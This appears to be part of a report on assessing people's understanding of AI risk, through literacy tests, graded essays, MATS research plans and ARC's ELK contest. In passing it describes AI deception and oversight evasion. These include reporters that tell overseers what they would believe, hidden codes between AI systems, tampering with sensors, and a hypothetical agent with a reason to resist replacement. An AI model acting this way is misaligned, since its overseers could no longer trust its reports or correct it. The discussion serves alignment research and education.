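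### Self-ratings and test scores

Field's respondents rated their own knowledge. Researchers have found that such ratings are barely related to scores on tests of AI literacy, the general ability to understand, use and judge AI systems.

In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) developed the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test for university students. To check whether scores predicted performance on a real task, they had 83 students with healthcare backgrounds use a chatbot to interpret charts of nurses' teamwork. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did about 0.22 standard deviations better on the task, after allowing for their skill at reading charts and an earlier attempt without the chatbot. Students' ratings of their own ability with ChatGPT did not predict how well they did.

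Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, collected 282 questions from existing tests and online courses and narrowed them to 51, which they call the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS). AICOS scores predicted scores on a five-question technical quiz fairly well. Participants took the quiz in the same session and it was also multiple choice, so this result mainly shows that people who know facts about AI also know facts about computing.

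In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared schoolteachers' scores on a test they wrote with the teachers' self-ratings on similar topics. Among 186 teachers with some previous AI education, 75 belonged to a group that rated itself slightly above average but scored average or below. No such group appeared among the 102 teachers with no previous AI education. The courses may have given people more confidence than ability, but the teachers weren't tested before their courses, so confident people may instead have been keener to enrol.

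| Test | People tested | Questions | Reliability | Correlation between self-rating and score | What scores predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLAT | 355 students | 20 | 0.80 | Not reported | Performance on a task with a chatbot |
| AICOS | 514 German-speaking adults | 51 | 0.83 | 0.04 | Score on a technical quiz (correlation 0.42) |
| Teachers' test | 288 Taiwanese teachers | 18 | 0.85 | 0.07 to 0.24 | Not tested |

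The reliability figures are values of Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who do well on some of a test's questions also do well on the others. Researchers usually consider values above 0.7 acceptable. Alpha doesn't measure whether someone would get the same score if they retook the test a month later.

Measurement noise can't explain the low correlations. The self-rating questionnaire that Markus and colleagues used had a reliability of 0.77, and the standard correction for noise in both measures raises the correlation only from 0.04 to 0.05. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined this result with two others from the same German research programme and estimated a correlation of 0.055 (95% interval about -0.05 to 0.16). Field's respondents may have judged themselves more accurately, because "Have you heard of this term?" is a more concrete question than "How good are you at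 using AI?"

None of the three tests has a section on severe AI risk. AICOS treats safety as one part of AI ethics. GLAT kept a question on what counts as artificial general intelligence, but Jin and colleagues dropped one on why model alignment matters because it did a poor job of separating strong students from weak ones. Only 30% gave the intended answer, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Two of the options were defensible, one saying that alignment makes AI systems safer and closer to human values, and the other that it makes responses fit what users ask for.

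Verí reviewed 24 publications and didn't list severe risk among the four areas that competent use of AI requires. One of the four, controlling AI agents, comes close to safety reasoning because it includes giving an agent no more access than it needs and checking its claim to have finished a job. Verí found no validated test of individuals that covers the whole area.

### What the questions ask people to do

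Test scores are better evidence than self-ratings, but they can still depend on vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues object that some GLAT questions require technical terms such as "tokenization," so a teacher may get them wrong only because they don't know the jargon. They wrote their own questions as scenarios. In one, the candidate must choose which of four tasks most needs a chatbot set to a high "temperature," and the correct answer is brainstorming new character designs for a video game.

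Raising a chatbot's temperature setting makes its output more varied. A teacher who knows that brainstorming benefits from variety but has never seen the term "temperature" can only guess at the answer. The question could instead ask which task most needs varied, unpredictable answers, but then almost everyone would get it right, which suggests that most of the difficulty came from the term.

One GLAT scenario has a similar weakness. Doctors distrust an accurate AI model because they can't see how it reaches its conclusions, and the candidate has to pick the term for this problem, "black box." A more demanding question would be what evidence should make the doctors more willing to rely on the model.

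Clearer Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Quiz* is a public quiz on AI safety with 12 multiple-choice questions. Its announcement gives three examples:

- **How much money are companies investing in AI?** This is pure recall, and the answer changes every year.
- **How do AI systems compare in complexity to animal brains?** This is recall too, and the answer depends on what one counts, since the parameters of an AI model only loosely resemble the connections in a brain.
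- **Why does Skynet, the AI in *Terminator*, attack humanity with nuclear weapons?** In the second film its operators panic and try to shut it down. Anyone who remembers the scene can answer. Someone who hasn't seen it might work out the answer by thinking about why an AI would resist shutdown, which makes this an accidental transfer question.

People who take the quiz see how their score compares with other people's and with ChatGPT's. This comparison suits a quiz meant to interest the public, but if the other nine questions are similar, a high score is weak evidence of understanding. Asking which change to Skynet would have removed its reason to attack would test understanding better, even among fans of the films.

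### When experts dispute the answer

A multiple-choice test needs an answer key, but experts disagree about the correct answers to many questions about AI risk. One GLAT question is "Should we impose restrictions on the outputs of generative AI technologies?" It has two "yes" options and two "no" options. The intended answer is presumably yes, because restrictions prevent harmful or misleading content. A student who thinks restrictions would do more harm by hindering innovation would lose a mark for a political opinion.

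About 80% of students in the pilot gave the intended answer, and the question passed the statistical checks because students who did well overall tended to choose that answer. Those checks can't detect this kind of flaw, since an opinion common among well-informed students will also correlate with high scores.

Field's statements would cause more problems in a quiz. Suppose an examiner asked, true or false, whether we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, and marked "false" as correct. On Field's scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.29, so nearly all of them would get the mark. The academics averaged 2.93, so they would probably split. The examiner might then report that people who score badly worry less about AI, but the answer key would have guaranteed that result by marking the less worried answer wrong. MATS's risk-ranking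 question has the same weakness.

Asking what experts believe has the same problem. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry. This is consistent with Field's 77%, because someone can think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation. But if a quiz asked whether most AI researchers worry about catastrophe, the answer marked correct would depend on which survey the examiner used.

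Slanted questions can also make people refuse to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a large survey because he thought many of its questions assumed that AI is an existential threat. A job applicant can't easily decline and will probably give whatever answer the employer seems to want.

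One remedy is to ask candidates to identify an argument's claims. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs three sceptical arguments, including the "distraction argument" (roughly, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does). Believers and sceptics should be able to agree that this argument doesn't require extinction to be impossible. However, candidates can memorise summaries of arguments, and these questions don't cover whether an argument is any good. An examiner may also write a weak version of an argument they dislike, so someone who accepts the argument should check the answer key.

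Another approach is to ask what follows from stated premises. Suppose the crane agent's only goal is early departures, it plans a month ahead, and it knows that its replacement will delay some ships. A correct answer would be that the agent has a reason to prevent the replacement, but that we can't conclude it would succeed. A sceptic can accept this answer because it doesn't depend on whether real agents are like that. But a large part of safety reasoning is finding out what goals a real system has and how far ahead it plans, which the question doesn't test. A student who is good at logic puzzles may also get full marks while knowing nothing about AI. Examiners could check this by trying the questions on a few such students.

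The safest answer key covers only settled facts, but it leaves out most of what makes AI risk difficult. Settled facts can also become outdated. For example, GLAT includes a question on whether a language model is unlikely to summarize the latest market trends accurately in real time. The intended answer seems to be yes, because the model's training data stops at a certain date. That answer still holds for a model on its own, but a chatbot that can search the web may do it easily.

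Questions that state their premises are probably the best choice for testing understanding of severe risk. They at least make candidates reason about it, and an examiner can use other formats to test how candidates judge real systems.

### Hidden questions and fresh variants

Jin and colleagues published every GLAT question with its answer, which lets other researchers check the test but also lets anyone memorise the 20 answers in an evening. Correcting scores for guessing, as a later study that used GLAT did (*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing*, 2025), doesn't solve this problem. The usual correction for four-option questions subtracts a third of a mark for each wrong answer, so someone who guesses throughout and gets 5 right and 15 wrong scores zero. But someone who has memorised the answers gets none wrong, so the correction doesn't lower their score.

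People can also see the answers in advance without trying to cheat. Of the 51 AICOS questions, 12 come from quizzes in online AI courses, so people who took those courses may remember the questions. Markus and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up and used scripts to record when they left the browser tab. Neither scripts nor a proctor can stop people from using answers they already know.

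Keeping questions hidden slows the loss, although some will still leak. It also prevents outsiders from criticising the answer key. If Jin and colleagues had kept GLAT secret, nobody else could have objected to its question about restrictions. A reasonable compromise is to publish questions after retiring them and let a few independent reviewers, including sceptics about AI risk, see the ones in use.

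New variants of a question make a memorised answer less useful because the correct answer can change. Verí suggests scenarios in which one premise changes partway through. In the crane question, an examiner can vary whether the agent plans beyond Friday, whether its replacement would delay ships, and whether it can do anything about the switch. That gives eight versions, and the agent has both a reason and a way to interfere in only one of them.

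Someone who has memorised "yes, it might interfere" would be right on one of the eight versions, but someone who always answers "no" would be right on the other seven. The examiner therefore has to use the "yes" version about half the time, so that either memorised answer earns only about half marks.

Candidates who practise on enough variants will notice that all three conditions must hold. By then they have learned part of the idea, at least for cranes. The examiner can test whether they can apply it elsewhere by rewriting the question to be about an AI agent that assigns hospital beds. Changing a premise can also make a question much easier or ambiguous, so examiners need to try out each variant as they would any new question.

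## How well do graded essays show understanding?

A graded essay can show more understanding than a multiple-choice answer, because the writer has to find an argument instead of recognising one in a list. But one reader's mark is often unreliable, and a writer may be able to raise it by agreeing with the reader. AI safety courses also set relatively few essays. Technical courses tend to ask for experiments, and some popular courses give a certificate to everyone who finishes.

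### What courses ask students to write

Stanford University's AI governance course assigns something close to a traditional essay. Students from outside the law school write a philosophy paper of 3,000 to 3,500 words about what should be done, and for many it is their first. Law students write longer papers and may use AI tools if they disclose how, but a paper containing anything an AI model made up gets a failing grade.

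Harvard's course relies more on experiments. According to *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), applicants had to reproduce a variant of a published experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* explains that the staff chose students by their score on this homework, their interest and their background. The final projects in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) were original research, such as a study of how one model can pick up another's liking for owls from lists of numbers. Students can't complete this work just by knowing the vocabulary, because their code has to run. But a student can reproduce an experiment correctly without knowing whether the result would hold for a more powerful system.

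BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that has trained about 12,000 people, runs free online courses. For each of the five units of its *AGI Strategy* course, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then discuss the material for two hours with about eight others and an expert. The course's sections include "Bring the arguments together" and "Your assessment of the situation." Everyone who completes the course gets a certificate to show employers, and BlueDot mentions no pass mark. In its two-hour introductory course, completing all the exercises unlocks the certificate, according to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*. An employer can infer from these certificates that the holder did the work, but not that anyone judged it to be good.

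In BlueDot's June 2024 course on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, participants had five weeks to complete a project of about 20 hours. Judges gave each project separate scores from 1 to 5 for communication, relevance to the safety of advanced AI, and research quality. *AI alignment project evaluation criteria* (Jones, 2024) describes what each score requires. A project gets the top score for research quality if it "blows you away" and a judge would send it to people working in the area. That is a fair description of excellent research, but two judges could easily disagree about which projects meet it.

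In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reports that half the participants submitted a project and that judges rated 56% of the submissions as high-quality. He thought participants had learned the course's techniques very well, but that most had only gone from "poor" to "okay" at telling good research ideas from bad ones. These impressions come from interviews and projects rather than test scores, but they are consistent with the difference between recall and reasoning.

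BlueDot also used the scores to test whether feedback helped, by giving it on a random half of 81 project proposals. In BlueDot Impact's *Is proposal feedback helpful*, judges rated 49% of the projects that received feedback as high-quality, compared with 60% of those that didn't. Only about 33 people in each group submitted a project, so the difference would have had to be about 24 points to be statistically significant, and it was not. BlueDot did not publish how often its judges agreed with each other, so readers can't tell how much of the variation in scores came from inconsistent marking.

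### How often readers agree

In 1961 Paul Diederich and two colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, gave 300 essays by first-year college students to 53 readers. The readers, who included English teachers, scientists, lawyers, editors and business executives, each sorted essays into nine piles by general merit, without being told what merit meant. Between them, they put about a third of the essays in all nine piles and every essay in at least five.

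The typical correlation between two readers was only 0.31. This is more telling than some eccentric marks, which were inevitable with 53 readers. Diederich found groups of readers who cared about different things, such as ideas, organisation, style, or spelling and grammar, so the disagreement wasn't all carelessness.

A rubric specifies which of these readers should reward. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses* (Rubin and Grissom, 2026) studied answers from would-be school principals in Tennessee. One question asked whether they would hire a strict teacher with excellent results or a popular one with weaker results. Trained scorers used a rubric with sample answers to rate how convincing the reasoning was, from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 1 means they always gave the same score. They agreed less (0.56) about which priorities the writer had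 expressed, such as academic achievement or fit with the school's culture.

We can't attribute all of the improvement on Diederich's readers to the rubric, because the scorers also had training and the answers averaged only 49 words. Readers can also agree without judging well. Suppose a rubric for the crane question gives one point for mentioning the replacement's goal and another for asking whether the agent plans beyond Friday. Readers would rarely disagree about whether an essay did either, but a candidate who listed every consideration they could think of would collect both points without explaining why either consideration matters.

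Averaging several readers also makes marks more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If one reader's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* readers has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A reliability of 0.5 means that half the variation in marks comes from real differences between essays and half from readers' errors. Averaging two readers' marks halves the error variation, so the reliability rises to 1/1.5, or 0.67. Averaging four readers' marks cuts the error variation to a quarter, so the reliability rises to 1/1.25, or 0.8.

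| Source of the one-reader figure | One reader | Two readers | Four readers | Nine readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diederich, no rubric | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Hypothetical | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Rubin and Grissom, rubric and short answers | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

If all the noise in the hypothetical test described earlier came from a single reader, using four readers would cut the failure rate for someone five points above the pass mark from three in ten to about one in six.

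However, some of the noise will come from the choice of question, because a candidate may happen to know about its topic, such as ports. If half the noise comes from this source, adding readers cannot raise the reliability above 0.67, and the examiner needs to set more essays to raise it further.

### AI models as graders

Extra readers add many hours of marking. If each of MATS's 2,200 summer applicants wrote two long answers and four readers spent ten minutes on every answer, the marking would take more than 2,900 hours. AI models could do it much faster.

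Rubin and Grissom had six models mark the principals' answers ten times each and compared the models' average scores with the human average. When the prompt contained only the rubric's instructions, agreement about the quality of the reasoning ranged from 0.40 to 0.63. When it also included sample answers with explanations of their scores, the best two models reached 0.74. That is close to the 0.79 between human scorers, but the comparison slightly favors the models, because averaging ten runs removes some of the noise in their scores, while the human figure is for individual scorers. All six models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

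The models also gave higher scores for reasoning than humans did, with averages between 3.1 and 3.4 compared with 2.9. If a model adds the same amount to every score, candidates stay in the same order, but more of them reach a fixed pass mark. An examiner therefore needs humans to mark some of the answers too. In this study, samples of between 8% and 30% of the answers were enough to estimate the agreement between humans and models to within 5%. The models' confidence ratings helped less, because 91% of those for this question were between 0.6 and 1.

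RAND, an American research organisation, tested AI graders on persuasive essays and on questions about biology and safety. Its best method reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with its baseline graders. That method graded at least as well as a small group of non-expert humans and cost far less. Matching non-experts is a low standard for essays on AI risk, though, because non-experts may not notice that an argument is familiar or skips a step.

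Ten runs of one model are also not equivalent to ten readers. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that readers make independent errors, but a model that scores long essays too highly will probably do so on every run. Candidates can exploit such a bias by giving their drafts to the same model and revising until the score goes up.

### The "write it from scratch" test

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has proposed a far more demanding test, in which nobody sets a question. It appears in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points about why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Point 41 is that reading the list can't make someone a core alignment researcher, because that takes "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you."

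His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first failure to align a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, so researchers could not learn from it.
2. Researchers must therefore notice the main difficulties in advance, without waiting for an accident or for somebody to point them out.
3. Reading a list of difficulties and agreeing with it doesn't show that a person can do this.
4. Writing the list unprompted does show it, and the same ability allows a person to find and fix the list's mistakes.
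5. Nobody else published such a list during the five years or so in which Yudkowsky was busy with other things.
6. So probably nobody else has the ability.

The third step is hard to dispute, because agreeing with a list is even easier than memorising a definition of instrumental convergence. The other steps are more doubtful.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a lot beforehand from experiments on weaker systems. If he is right, the second step is too strong, because someone who is poor at foreseeing problems but quick to learn from experiments could still do important work.

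Christiano rejects the inference from other people's silence. He thinks Yudkowsky's list is mostly rhetoric or teaching and collects points that people had already made, so other researchers had little reason to write it. He also says that a report from his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. About half of the report's difficulties overlap with the list. One difficulty in the report is that if we judge an AI by what our sensors show, it can do well by tampering with the sensors. If Christiano is right, other people had already passed something like the test by writing a different list.

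How much we can infer from the silence also depends on how many capable people would have bothered to write. If ten people were able to write such a list and each had a 2% chance per year of publishing one, the chance that none of them did so in five years would be 36%. *AGI Ruin* also allows that someone may have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up clearly, though Yudkowsky isn't hopeful about this.

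The fourth step treats writing the list and correcting it as one ability, but Yudkowsky gives little argument for this. Christiano's reply raises many objections to the list. He wrote them after reading it, so they don't count as unprompted, but if even a few are right, he has done some of the correcting that Yudkowsky wants. An examiner who gave him no credit for that would be ignoring good evidence.

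No examiner can set this test now. Asking candidates why AI might kill everyone already prompts them, and they can read Yudkowsky's list of reasons beforehand. Someone who had worked out half the points alone could not prove it. Keeping the list secret would have solved only part of the problem, because a test of what people do unasked stops working once they know they are taking it.

People can still use essays to test their own understanding. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk, something's wrong* recommends writing your own threat model, a specific account of how a harm would come about, from scratch and without references. The places where you get stuck show which assumptions you have been taking on trust. This works because nobody is grading the result, so the writer has no reason to cheat. For candidates who might cheat, an examiner could describe an unpublished safety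 proposal and ask what might go wrong with it, without hinting at how many problems there are.

### Writing what the grader believes

An applicant can also game an essay without copying any of it, by finding out who will grade it, studying what those people have published, and arguing for their conclusions in their vocabulary. Suppose such an essay says that the crane agent would resist replacement "because of instrumental convergence." A grader who already accepts the argument may fill in the missing steps without noticing. A sceptic is more likely to ask for them, so the two graders could give the same sentence different marks.

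Candidates can also learn from a published rubric what to echo. Under BlueDot's 2024 criteria, a project on privacy breaches with no link to advanced AI scored 1 for relevance, while one that clearly addressed catastrophic harm from advanced AI scored 3. Explaining the connection raised the score to 4, and adding a strong theory of change, an account of how the work would reduce the harm, could raise it to 5. This is a sensible standard for a course about catastrophic risk, and publishing it was fair to participants, but someone who had learned a standard theory of change could perhaps go from 3 to 5 with a few paragraphs. Because BlueDot gave research quality double weight, those two points added as much to the total as one extra point for research quality.

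Graders may also mistake disagreement for a lack of understanding. Jones says participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thinks should motivate them. Many probably had misunderstood, but a participant who followed the whole argument and rejected it, as Thorstad does, might look much the same to a judge.

Nobody appears to have measured how much echoing the grader's views helps in essays on AI risk. An examiner could do so by writing pairs of essays that argue equally well for opposite conclusions and giving each grader one essay from each pair at random. If graders who worry about AI gave consistently higher marks to the essays arguing that AI is dangerous, the difference would show how much agreement raised the marks.

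Adding readers with the same opinion doesn't remove this bonus. It may even make the marking look more reliable, because the readers will favour the same essays. Recruiting readers who disagree about AI risk would help, although they would also disagree more about the marks. Another option is to assign each candidate a side by coin toss, so that readers can't treat the conclusion as a sign of the writer's opinion.

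### The ideological Turing test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter version of this idea in 2011. In his ideological Turing test, a person argues for a view they reject and tries to pass as one of its supporters. The name comes from Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Caplan was responding to the economist Paul Krugman's claim that liberals understood conservatives better than conservatives understood liberals. He suggested that he join an online chat with five liberal social scientists, where liberal readers would question all six and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians.

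A candidate who is worried about AI risk would write an essay as a sceptic, and sceptics would judge the essay. A sceptical candidate would write as a worried person, for worried judges. This tests understanding without rewarding agreement. A sceptic applying to a safety fellowship could get full marks without pretending to have changed their mind, and a worried applicant would have to learn what sceptics actually think.

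However, the test practically requires people to echo the judges' vocabulary, because a phrase that no real sceptic would use gives the writer away. Many people who hold a view also don't understand the arguments for it very well, so a candidate who sounds like a typical believer might pass with a mediocre essay, while one who makes the best possible case might arouse suspicion. Judges could instead rate how well each essay argues for their view, with some essays by real supporters mixed in for comparison.

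Candidates could also lie about their beliefs to get the easier task. The simplest fix is to make everyone write both essays, so that the examiner doesn't need to know which one is sincere.

Certifying individuals this way would take many judgements. Suppose each judge sees a real essay and an impostor's, and has to pick out the impostor's. A judge who can't tell the difference will be right half the time. An examiner needs roughly 200 judgements to distinguish reliably between a candidate whom judges catch 50% of the time and one whom they catch 60% of the time. The test is more practical for comparing groups, such as testing whether worried researchers understand sceptics better than sceptics understand them.

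In 2011 the blogger Leah Libresco ran an ideological Turing test on religion, in which Christians and atheists answered questions both as themselves and as the other side, and readers voted on which answers were sincere. Nobody appears to have published a trial on AI risk, although people in the field sometimes mention the test. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky could pass it for people who disagree with him. Yudkowsky had earlier written that he didn't claim to be able to pass as a supporter of Christiano's approach. These are only opinions, but they suggest that even people who have argued with each other for years might fail.

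"Write as a sceptic" could also mean several things, because many of Field's experts mixed worried and sceptical views. An examiner would do better to ask candidates to apply a particular position to a new case, such as what Thorstad would say about the crane agent. A candidate who has only memorised the bank robbery example might write that the agent has no reason to block its replacement. But Thorstad could accept that the agent has a reason and still doubt that it would act on that reason, because it may have other goals, such as following the port's instructions. People who share his view could mark whether the essay gets this right without guessing whether the writer believes it.

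## What does a report show once critics have examined it?

Criticism can show how people respond when someone finds a flaw in their argument, and whether they can find flaws in other people's. A graded essay shows little about how the writer responds to criticism, because the exchange ends when the essay is handed in. But organisers often collect criticism without scoring the author's reply, and expert judges of criticism have disagreed widely. In the best-documented case, research plans written by MATS fellows, the marks hardly matched mentors' opinions of the fellows.

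### Defending a report and criticising one

Criticism can reveal a difference in understanding between two candidates whose reports might have earned the same mark as essays. Suppose both argue that the crane agent has no reason to block Friday's replacement, because it starts each day with no memory of the last. A critic points out that the agent can leave itself notes in the schedule's comments field. A candidate who understands how much the argument depended on memory will see that notes could carry a plan from one day to the next, and will weaken the conclusion or suggest that the engineers clear the comments every night. A candidate who doesn't understand this may leave the conclusion unchanged and add a sentence calling for further research.

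The examiner should also include a bad objection, such as that the agent might be conscious, because a candidate who gives in to every objection may understand the report no better than one who gives in to none. A good candidate will say that whether the agent is conscious makes no difference to whether it would block the replacement.

What a revised report shows depends partly on who chose the objections it answers. *AI-Plans.com*, a funding page for a website that collects plans for making AI safe, says that authors can choose which critiques to address and then post a new version. This is a reasonable way to improve a plan, but it would let a candidate avoid the hardest objection.

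When candidates act as the critics, they can all work on the same report, which makes them easier to compare. They also can't steer towards a topic they have prepared. The exercise shows whether they can find a flaw that nobody has pointed out, which is a small part of what Yudkowsky's "write it from scratch" test requires. It doesn't show whether they could write a plan that survives criticism.

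### The MATS research plan

MATS requires its fellows to write a plan for their own research during the programme. *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for the summer 2024 cohort, asks for about two to five pages and estimates that writing them will take five to eight hours. Graders mark the plan out of 100.

| Part | Points | What graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | How much the project could reduce the risk, whether it is feasible, and whether other people neglect it |
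| Theory of change | 40 | A reasonable account of how the work would help, its main assumptions, ways it could fail or do harm, and clear reasoning |
| Planned activities | 40 | Specific and measurable outputs, enough time and resources, and a timeline |

The theory of change requires the most reasoning about risk. A fellow who plans to test whether AI agents interfere with their own replacement, for example, has to explain how the result would make anyone safer and what that depends on. One assumption is that the agents can tell they are about to be replaced. If they can't, a reassuring result means very little. A fellow who writes down this assumption has understood something about the problem.

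The threat model section requires less than its name suggests. Fellows are supposed to give a plausible threat model, but the three rubric items cover the project's importance, feasibility and neglectedness, and none gives points for whether the threat model makes sense. The instructions also link to eight well-known sources of threat models, so a fellow can borrow one.

A competent project manager who knew nothing about AI risk could earn most of the points for planned activities. The main exceptions are the points for outputs that would show whether the project succeeded and for how the timeline would change if it failed. A plan with full marks for activities and half marks for everything else would score 70.

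In winter 2023–24, ten MATS alumni graded that cohort's plans, and the median score was 76. The medians for the three parts were 15 out of 20, 32 out of 40 and 32 out of 40. That hypothetical plan would have scored only six points below the overall median.

The plan is also practice for a grant application, and fellows are told in the instructions that it is important to explain research persuasively to funders. In the same winter cohort, 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on AI risk, and 30 got money. Grantmakers have good reason to look for flaws, but a fellow who writes for a fund that already takes the risk of catastrophe seriously may never have to argue that the risk is serious.

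As a test, the research plan is still close to an ordinary graded essay. Peers and mentors can criticise drafts, but the rubric gives no points for responding to criticism, and MATS promises its own feedback only by the end of the programme. The marks are therefore evidence of how well fellows write plans, but little evidence of how well they defend them.

### Do mentors think well of fellows with good plans?

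MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares plan scores in three later cohorts with mentors' ratings of the same fellows and with their publications after the programme. It is one of 31 unsigned web analyses that MATS generated on 10 May 2026 to help design its next selection round. The written conclusions in these analyses sometimes contradict the tables. For example, this analysis calls the correlations with publications "generally positive," although both are negative for the eighth cohort. The figures below therefore come from the tables.

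| Cohort | Fellows with mentor ratings | Rank correlation with mentors' ratings | With having published | With number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 72 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Eighth | 98 | 0.11 | -0.03 | -0.04 |
| Ninth | 86 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The apparent decline in the correlation with mentors' ratings may be due to chance. In cohorts of this size, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.1, so two cohorts with the same true correlation could easily differ by as much as the seventh and ninth do. Combining the three cohorts gives a correlation of about 0.13, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.25. These results therefore rule out a strong correlation between the scores but not a weak one.

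Inconsistent marking also lowers correlations. If plan scores and mentors' ratings each had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation without that noise would be twice as high, or about 0.26. MATS's earlier selection of applicants probably lowers the correlation too, as it lowered the AUC among finalists. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* adds that performance depends a lot on factors such as the project and how well fellow and mentor suit each other. Noise probably explains part of the weak result, but only severe noise could explain all of it.

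Graders and mentors may also be judging different abilities. Mentors see weeks of experiments and meetings, while graders read a few pages about how the project would reduce risk. MATS suggests this could explain the ninth cohort's low figure, because that cohort's rubric was the most ambitious and may have measured something mentors don't look for.

Mentors rate fellows' knowledge of AI safety, along with their skill in the field, research execution and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that the four ratings tend to rise and fall together. A single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation, compared with about 25% if the ratings were unrelated. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's code also gives them a higher mark for safety knowledge. Some of the overlap may be real, since able people are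 often good at several things. Either way, even a good test of reasoning about risk could correlate weakly with the safety knowledge ratings, because they mostly reflect how good the mentor thinks the fellow is overall.

Publications are an even worse measure, because a fellow can publish an excellent paper without having thought much about how it would prevent a catastrophe.

The remaining explanation is a weak rubric. A fellow can satisfy many of its items by explaining or including something, even in a paragraph that isn't very good. MATS could test this by having several graders mark the same plans independently, then comparing marks for the theory of change alone with mentors' ratings of safety knowledge alone. Until someone does, a high plan score is poor evidence that a fellow's mentor thinks well of them, and it is unclear how well the score measures their understanding. MATS recommends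 keeping the plan as an exercise but not using it in place of mentors' ratings.

### A contest decided by counterexamples

In January and February 2022, Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ran a contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report truthfully what it knows. A proposal had to survive criticism to succeed.

In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief hacks the camera so that the diamond still seems to be on its pedestal. The system's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone, so ARC wants to train a "reporter" that reads this state and answers questions honestly. But training could instead produce a reporter that gives whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. The two kinds of reporter give the same answers in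 every case that people can check.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered at least $5,000 for any proposed training method that survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far. An especially promising new idea could earn $50,000. Whenever ARC published a new counterexample, later entries had to survive that one too, so copying an entry that the new counterexample broke was a poor strategy.

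Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change when the real situation changes, even if the video stays the same. ARC replied that a reporter could use the system's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the video, so its answers would vary without being true. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind earned only honourable mentions.

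Other entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers were useful to a second AI system. A reporter could defeat this by hiding a code in its phrasing. Entrants who didn't address this problem also got honourable mentions. Those who blocked the obvious codes won prizes, because ARC had to imagine a subtler one, such as a code hidden in invented facts about the far side of the moon. The subtlety of the counterexample needed to break a proposal thus served as a rough score.

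The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round of its ELK contest and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

The judges were pleasantly surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but had underestimated how similar they would be. Several contained ideas that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. This is less of a problem for a test of understanding than for a search for new ideas, because someone who reinvents a known idea has still done the reasoning. However, a judge can't easily tell whether an entrant reinvented an idea or borrowed it. One prizewinner estimated that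 reading a comment by another entrant, Scott Viteri, had doubled their chance of having their idea. They suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize, which is half the credit for the half that the comment contributed.

ARC admitted to making fuzzy judgement calls and to using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. An exchange in the comments on the results corrected a misunderstanding that would have stood after a single reading. One entrant objected that ARC's counterexample didn't apply to their proposal. A judge admitted misremembering the proposal, restated it and asked for corrections. The entrant corrected a mistake in their own formula and explained the idea again. The judge then agreed that the proposal looked more promising than those that hidden codes could defeat, and sketched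 a new objection.

ARC also used the contest to find potential researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 207* reports that Mark Xu of ARC would consider someone with a technical degree but little experience of alignment a good fit for research in it if they could understand the problem in 10 to 20 hours and find a plausible answer in another ten. Xu didn't claim that people who failed to do this were a bad fit. Holden Karnofsky, who has almost no formal technical education, spent 20 to 30 hours and would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. He had an advantage, though, because he had often discussed AI safety with Christiano.

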